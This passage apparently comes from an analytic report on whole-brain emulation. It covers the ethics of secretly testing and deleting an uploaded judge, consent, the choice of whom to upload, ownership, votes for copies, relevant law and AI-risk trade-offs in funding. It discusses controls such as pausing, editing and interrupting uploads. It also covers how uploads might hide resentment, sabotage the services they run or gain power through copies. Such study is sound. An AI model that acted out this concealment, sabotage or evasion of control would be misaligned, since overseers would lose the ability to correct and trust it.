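Bradley and Saad argue against the defence that Emma can't complain if the company gives her enough pleasure to make her life good overall. Customers rarely pay extra for happier cows, so they may not pay extra for happier emulations, and the company may never provide the pleasure. Kindness also doesn't cancel an injury, and a good life for the final Emma does nothing for the earlier Emmas the company deleted. The company might claim instead that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse, but Bradley and Saad point out that if every company reasons this way, the companies together create the race they all fear.

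Doubt about whether Emma is conscious does not remove the problem. Bradley and Saad think it unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a human's. The company runs her and her copies for about ten billion subjective years in the last stage of testing, so a 1% chance makes the expected harm comparable to that of subjecting people to 100 million years of this treatment for certain.

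The case is weaker for the judge than for Emma. The judge would wake as a coherent adult, without millions of years of confusion, and if the copy were faithful, nobody would need to train values into her. Some of the limits are also normal for powerful people. Presidents have their official acts recorded and can't decide how long to stay in office. Confining an innocent person doesn't always wrong her either, since a fair quarantine confines people who have done nothing wrong. But a quarantine ends, and the people who impose it didn't deliberately create the disease. Neither comparison justifies deceiving the judge and then deleting the deceived copy.

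Sandberg also told Live Science that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whom researchers would have a duty to look after. In a passage quoted by BioEdge, he adds that if it would be wrong to switch off a human in the same condition, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. Laboratories could end up with many such "patients" and no realistic hope of a cure. Restoring a healthy upload from a backup seems less serious to him. He calls it a partial death, because the upload loses only her memories since the last save. By that standard, if the judge is deleted after an hour's test, she loses only her memories of that hour, provided the surviving copy counts as her.

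The power to pause, edit or switch off the uploaded judge protects the public from her, but it also leaves her at the mercy of whoever holds it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a healthy child, with an implant that lets one man change the child's personality or kill the child at any time. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for the man to accept if everyone always acted justly, but not if people were cruel. Whether it is right to create someone so vulnerable therefore depends on how the people around her can be expected to act.

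### Consent before the scan

The judge has one advantage over Emma. While she was alive, with her values untouched, the judge could read the whole plan and agree to it or refuse. Any consent Emma gives comes after the process that shaped her to give it.

Whether the judge's signature binds the upload depends partly on whether the upload is her. If it is a new person, she has agreed to experiments on somebody else. Chomanski notes that an emulation can't accept or reject its vulnerability before it exists. A mother can't commit her unborn daughter to an adult life in a laboratory, and the judge would have no more right to commit a new person who shared her memories.

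If the upload is the same person as the judge, her signature counts for more but still has limits. People can leave a medical trial whatever they signed, and courts won't enforce a contract to be a slave. But a soldier who enlists for three years can't resign on the morning of a battle. These cases suggest that advance consent could bind the upload for a short, stated period to conditions the judge understood when she signed. She knew what it was like to have strangers watch her at work, but she couldn't know how it would feel to learn that engineers had deleted 300 copies of her.

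Copying makes the signature even harder to interpret. Live Science reports that Sandberg asked whether a contract applies to both copies when a party to it is copied. It would be safest to ask each copy whether it agrees when it starts. Sandberg also leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for a lethal experiment if a backup will replace it. Current rules on self-experimentation would forbid this.

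A person can consent in advance to secret tests by agreeing to be deceived without knowing when. Shop assistants, for example, accept that some customers may be inspectors. But the upload would remember consenting, so she would suspect that every unusual case was a test. The engineers could erase that memory, but then she would no longer know what she had agreed to.

If consent given before the scan does not bind the upload, the government could still keep the safeguards that limit the powers of her office. It could deny her command of the police, limit the chips she runs on, require licences for copies, keep her near human speed and record her official acts. It could test her openly if she agreed at the time. Officials could pause her in a real emergency, provided they had a duty to restart her. Validating emulation on animals would not require her consent, though it might still wrong the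 animals. The government would have to give up secret reruns that ended in deletion, routine resets, and edits to her values against her will.

An upload would also have to be able to refuse a test safely. If she would be deleted for declining, her agreement isn't real consent, so the government would have to be ready to run her for as long as she wished to live, even if she never worked for it. If it gave up secret reruns, it would know less about how she behaved when she thought nobody could stop her. It might reasonably let her serve as one of several judges, under a human court that could overturn her decisions, but it would have much weaker grounds for letting her run the country.

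## Selection, ownership, rights and law

People who agree on little else accept the judge's rulings as fair, which makes her an easy choice. A real society might have no such person, or it might have several, each with supporters who distrust the others. It would have to decide which people to emulate and how many, who controls the technology, and what rights uploads have, with very little help from existing law.

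### Choosing the person

A committee could test a thousand candidates for fairness and pick the highest scorer. The top score out of a thousand is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, partly because of luck. If test scores correlate at 0.5 with how fairly people would govern, the winner's expected fairness is 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average, which is still fairer than about 95% of people. But 0.5 is probably optimistic, since a high score for honesty did not protect leaders from the effect of power in the Swiss experiments. Candidates would also train for the test, and the committee might favour people like its own members.

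A lottery gives ambitious people no advantage. Ancient Athens filled most of its offices this way, although it elected its generals. The risk from a bad pick depends on how many seats there are. If 2% of people have no working conscience, a lottery for a single ruler has a 2% chance of picking one of them. A lottery for 500 seats would pick about ten such people, but the other 490 members could outvote them.

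Unlike a test or a lottery, an election would give the upload the agreement of many of the people she will govern. It also favours candidates who want power and campaign well. Voters usually accept the risk of a bad choice because they can correct it at the next election. If they elect an upload once, for an unlimited term, they can't correct a mistake, and people born later never get to vote on her. An election is therefore a good way to choose an upload only if she must keep winning elections to stay in power.

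If nobody sets a procedure for choosing who is emulated first, wealth will probably determine it, because the first emulations will be extremely expensive. *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, summarises an interview with Eckersley, who was then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The first danger he listed is that people with dangerous personalities, including sociopaths, could gain power through emulation. He also expected money to matter more than it does now. A billionaire who leads badly today will probably build an organisation that fails. An emulated billionaire could staff it with copies of himself who all want the same thing, so a thousand times the money might buy a thousand times the capacity. This is probably too simple, because a thousand copies of one man would lack the variety of skills in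 a good company, but he would no longer need to persuade talented people to work for him.

Some people have suggested starting with brains that cryonics companies have already frozen, which would avoid killing a volunteer. Only a few hundred people have been frozen. They wanted it and could afford it, but nobody selected them for fairness.

Courts choose jurors by combining several methods, and a government could choose whom to upload in the same way. It might draw fifty names by lot from everyone who passes a basic screening, let each large party strike out ten, and ask voters to approve one of the rest. The winner would rarely be anyone's favourite, but each large party could remove the people it feared most, which matters more when the winner will be hard to dismiss.

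### One person or several

Suppose that everyone the government might emulate has a 5% chance of abusing power. If it installs ten copies of one person, and they all behave alike, there is a 5% chance that all ten will abuse it. If it installs ten different people who decide by majority vote, at least six must go wrong together. When their chances are independent, the probability of this is the sum, for k from 6 to 10, of

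C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of ten. The total is about 0.0000028, or 3 in a million.

Choosing ten different people also raises the chance that at least one of them is bad, from 5% for ten copies of one person to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Ten people are therefore safer than ten copies only if none of them can do much harm alone. This is true of a council that votes on every order, but not of ten uploads who each command the police in one region.

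Real people's errors are also far from independent. The same laboratory would probably emulate all ten, so an error in its update rules would affect them all. The same committee would have picked them for the same qualities. Once in office they would read reports from the same AI systems, face the same temptations and talk to each other every day. The table shows how much this dependence matters when each person's own risk of abusing power is 5% in every row.

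| Ten uploads | A majority abuses power | At least one abuses power |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one person | 5% | 5% |
| Different people, independent | 0.0003% | 40% |
| Different people, with a 1% chance of a fault that corrupts them all | 1% | 34% |
| Different people who are tempted only in emergencies | 3.8% | 10% |

In the last row, an emergency has a 10% chance of arising, and each person then has a 50% chance of abusing power. In this case, ten different people who decide separately once the emergency begins are still nearly as dangerous as ten copies of one person.

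A government could make the errors less similar by using different laboratories, selection committees and AI advisers. Emulations of ten different people would cost no more to run than ten copies of one person. The extra expense would be scanning nine more brains, and the laboratories could use the same microscopes for all of them. But people with different values will also argue, and may not reach a decision in time in an emergency.

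The number of uploads outside the government matters too. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They call this a weaker prediction than their others. Presumably, laboratories would already have a stock of scans when somebody worked out how to run them, so no single upload would have a long head start. But more uploads could also mean more conflict. In the Open Philanthropy interview, Eckersley worried that rival groups of emulations might attack first out of fear of each other.

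### Monopoly or openness

A monopoly under strict regulation could take long pauses during an evolutionary search, because no competitor could get ahead by skipping them. It could also choose cautious people for the first scans and keep count of every copy.

The monopoly's owner would then have the power that people feared an upload might gain. A government with the monopoly could emulate its own supporters, and outsiders would have no comparable technology to help them resist it or even check its claims. An international body might be more trustworthy, but the precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working.

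Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards openness, provided people can secure the computers that run emulations. Published software is only dangerous to others when someone has the hardware to run it. If computers are secure, a group can run only as many uploads as it can pay for, and many groups can inspect the same code and keep pace with one another. But someone who hijacks a data centre can download everything else needed to run uploads. AI systems that are much better at attacking computers than at defending them would therefore weaken the case for openness considerably.

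People who disagree about whether one group should control emulation technology often fear different things. Those who worry most about accidents will want a monopoly, because a monopolist can slow down. Others worry more about the monopolist and will want many groups to have the technology. The same disagreement arises over whether AI companies should publish their models.

Laboratories can publish some of their work and withhold the rest. Publishing failed safety tests helps other laboratories avoid the same faults and gives rivals little advantage in a race. Publishing the emulation software is riskier. Publishing a person's scan without her agreement would be indefensible, because anyone with enough chips could then run a copy of her and do as they liked with it.

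An upload would have her own reasons to want open software. Whoever controls the program that runs her also controls what she sees and hears, and could feed her false information. If the code were public, experts she trusted could at least check it for hidden controls, provided they could confirm that her computers were running the same version. Today's researchers mostly work openly. Zanichelli and colleagues published the 24 datasets behind their survey of the field, although none of these could be used to run a person.

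Ownership could cause problems for an upload even if no owner is hostile. One company might own the judge's scan, another the software, and a third the computers. The software company might raise its prices, or it might go bankrupt and its creditors might treat her as an asset to sell or a service to cancel. A rule that nobody can own an upload would have to give somebody a duty to keep the upload running.

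### Votes and rights for copies

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley proposes allotting one vote to each original biological person. If the scan destroys her brain, her upload inherits her vote. If she survives the scan, or if the upload makes copies, they all share that one vote, so a rich candidate could not gain votes by paying for copies of himself.

Ten copies of a woman who share her one vote would still need a rule for using it. Suppose six support one party and four support another. If each casts a tenth of a vote, the parties get 0.6 and 0.4. If the copies hold a vote among themselves and cast one ballot, the first party gets the whole vote. Dividing the vote equally also creates an incentive to copy. One of the ten could make ninety more copies of herself, and those ninety-one would control 91% of the vote, leaving the other nine with a hundredth each. To prevent this, the law would have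 to require the others' consent to further copying, or permanently fix how the vote is divided when the first copies are made.

The rule would also look less fair as the copies grew apart. After thirty years in different cities, they might disagree about almost everything and have little contact, but still share a single vote. Dearnaley accepts that somebody will need rules for dividing the vote but does not propose any.

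He applies the same principle to human rights and moral worth, so that ten copies would have one person's share between them. This is much harder to defend. Dividing a vote makes sense because a vote is a share in a joint decision, but a conscious copy who is tortured suffers as much as any other person, however many copies exist. A better rule might give every copy full protection from harm while allowing the group only one vote. A right to go on running would cost the public a great deal if people could copy themselves freely, so the law could also require anyone who makes a copy to pay for its upkeep in advance.

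Restricting the votes of an upload's copies would not limit their influence in other ways. Ten copies could still earn ten incomes, write to ten newspapers and advise ten ministers, while all wanting the same result.

The rule also wouldn't stop uploads from eventually outvoting everyone else. Suppose a country has a million births a year, everybody lives to 80, and the voting age is 18. It has about 62 million living voters. If half of the people who die become uploads and keep their votes, uploads gain 500,000 voters a year and outnumber living voters after 124 years. People born in earlier centuries can then decide every election, even though nobody has cast more than one vote. The country could make an upload's vote expire after a few decades, or let uploads govern a separate territory. Either would leave uploads with no say over the country where most of their living relatives are.

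#### If uploads are refused rights

Dearnaley expects uploads to resent being slaves or second-class citizens as much as anyone would. People who planned to be uploaded would campaign for upload rights while they were still alive. He concludes that a society must either prevent uploading or, as far as it can, give uploads human rights. Even then, he would restrict their ability to copy, speed up or enhance themselves, or allow it only on conditions such as less mental privacy or close supervision by an aligned AI.

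A commenter objected that many past societies denied rights to most of their people and lasted a long time. Even today, no country lets everyone vote. Dearnaley replied that technology has made oppression more dangerous for the oppressors, because a few angry people with technical skills can now do enormous damage. The commenter then pointed out that the owners of the computers could switch troublesome uploads off, or copy them less often.

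The commenter is probably right about an upload who runs on a single company's machines and does nothing important. But a society that depends on uploads to run its hospitals or courts can't easily switch them off, and these uploads have the best opportunities for sabotage. Deleting every upload who complains would also select for those who hide their resentment. Dearnaley doubts that virtual luxuries, which might seem a cheaper way to keep uploads happy, would satisfy the ambitious ones, who would also want power, security, admiration, and comforts for their relatives in the physical world.

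The public may grant some of these rights with little resistance. In a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, experts predicted that within ten years of the creation of digital minds, about half of citizens would support protecting them from harm. They expected about a third to support civil rights as well. These are guesses about public opinion on minds that don't exist, and uploads who talk like a voter's dead relative might attract more sympathy than other digital minds.

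### What existing law covers

No legislature appears to have passed a law about uploads, but several laws on related subjects would affect them, starting with the scan. Anatomical gift laws in the United States let a person leave her body to research, so she could donate her brain for scanning. These laws were written for tissue, and they don't settle whether a laboratory may run an emulation made from the scan.

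Privacy law mostly protects the living. The European Union's general data-protection law does not apply to dead people, although member countries may add their own rules. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of brain-recording headsets, to delete data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. California's privacy law has covered neural data since 2025, but defines it as information obtained by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. The judge's scan would reveal far more about her than a headset could, but because it would show the structure of a dead brain, a company could argue that it contains no measurement of activity.

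UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. In it, they ask governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, for example from employers who want to monitor their workers' brains. The recommendation mainly covers what devices do to people with living nervous systems. It does not settle who should speak for an emulated person or whether anyone may delete her.

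Laws on digital replicas have limited relevance to uploads. In 2024 California restricted the use of replicas of dead performers, and Tennessee strengthened its protection of people's voices. The California law defines a digital replica as a realistic electronic representation of someone's voice or visual likeness. A film studio that used a dead actress's face without permission could break this law even if the replica reproduced nothing of her mind. An upload of the same actress that communicated only in text would probably fall outside it. A second California law may be a better model for consent. It makes some replica contracts unenforceable if they lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union representing her.

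#### An AI system or a person

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can affect the world. An upload would probably fit. An upload that reads evidence and issues a ruling is inferring a decision from its input, even if the emulation works only by solving equations about neurons. The definition includes implicit objectives, so nobody needs to have designed the objectives the upload pursues. A frozen emulation would probably fit too, because a system need not keep learning after its release.

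The Act is in force, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Systems that help courts interpret facts and apply the law count as high-risk, and the Act's preamble states that the final decision must remain with humans. Developers must build these systems so that a human supervisor can interrupt them. These rules would limit the emulated judge's power but would not protect her from the supervisor. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and those built solely for scientific research, so it would not cover many of the projects most likely to create an upload.

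Some of the EU AI Act's rules for powerful general-purpose models depend on how much computing went into training. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Copying a trained brain avoids most of that training. If regulators counted an upload's everyday learning as training, an upload that performed 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second would pass the threshold after about 193 days. If they didn't, the upload might never pass it, although the European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

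Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and inanimate objects, and North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The legislators were not thinking of uploads, and a court might decide that a copy of a human mind is not artificial intelligence in the intended sense. Under a law like Idaho's, the upload's lawyers would also have to persuade the court that a program running on computer chips is not an inanimate object.

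An upload might hold power even if the law doesn't treat her as a person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American company law could let software control a limited liability company that has no human members, though other lawyers doubt that courts would allow it. If he is right, an upload could own buildings, hire staff and sue people through a company while having no rights herself, not even legal protection against deletion. This would be dangerous both for her and for the public, who would have no clear way to hold her responsible.

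It is also unclear which country's law would apply. If an upload had one copy in Utah and another in Chile, it could legally be an object in Utah while its status in Chile remained undecided. If one copy committed a crime, neither jurisdiction has a rule on whether to punish the other copy.

### Whether to fund the research

The strongest reason to stop emulation research now is that its early results may help people build other kinds of AI. Researchers must emulate parts of a brain before they can emulate a whole one. A good model of how a small piece of mouse cortex learns would be far from a human upload, but an AI company could enlarge it, train it on tasks and combine it with its own systems. The company would get some of the brain's abilities without the human values that made emulation attractive.

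On this view, emulation research does harm from when it first produces something useful until it fully succeeds. Since a project is much more likely to stall halfway than to finish, its expected effect is bad even if a finished upload would be very good. Secrecy might prevent the harm, but it would be hard to maintain because the work would take decades and need experts from many fields, some of whom would leave for other jobs. Those who make this argument often compare emulation research with AI safety research, some of which ended up helping companies build more capable models.

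In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that researchers should understand the brain's innate drives long before they understand its learning algorithms. In his account, the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits that produce innate drives, including hunger and, he thinks, the drives behind compassion. If researchers understood the learning algorithms first, people could build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

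He thinks wiring maps would help much more with the drives than with the learning. A map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, which is only indirect evidence of how it learned. Scientists also already have a lot of data on small pieces of cortex, and a larger map would add little. The hypothalamus has many tangled, unique circuits that few researchers have time to trace by hand, so automatic mapping would save an enormous amount of work. Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, pointing out that existing maps omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Those structures might suggest how to design better rewards for AI.

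Byrnes doubts that emulation will come before brain-like AI, because anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it could build such an AI without copying a person. If complete human wiring maps already existed by then, he thinks emulation might arrive almost as soon. Even then, it could be delayed if, for example, the chips had to store memories in a different form from the brain's, because converting a person's memories could lose some of them.

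Byrnes and his critics disagree less than it seems, since he has said that he would also guess, without much confidence, that a typical project to emulate a whole brain does more harm than good. They still disagree about brain maps. His critics say that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, and that once someone publishes it, nobody can restrict it to people studying compassion. They also doubt that knowledge of human drives would be enough to make an AI safe.

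The memo that estimated 20,000 chips for each upload includes a rough calculation of the harm. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

so spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. With more cautious and more alarming assumptions, the answer ranges from 0.2 to 4 days. The benefit is small too. The same money would shorten the time needed to finish an emulation, once advanced AI exists, by about nine days.

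This calculation is a reasonable guide to ordinary grants, but it doesn't fully answer the argument about partial emulations. The 3% is an average based mainly on what AI developers have borrowed from neuroscience so far, and they have borrowed almost nothing in recent years. The critics are worried about a project that gets much further than any has yet and discovers something about learning that AI companies don't know. One such discovery might bring dangerous AI forward by years. Most projects would never make one, so the average speedup could be a day even if the worst case is a disaster.

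A funder who takes both sides seriously could choose projects by what they would leave behind if they stopped halfway. Mapping the hypothalamus would provide information about human drives, and better preservation would provide brains that somebody could scan later. Research into how cortical synapses learn would provide the knowledge about the brain that AI developers would most like to have, but a faithful upload also requires that knowledge.
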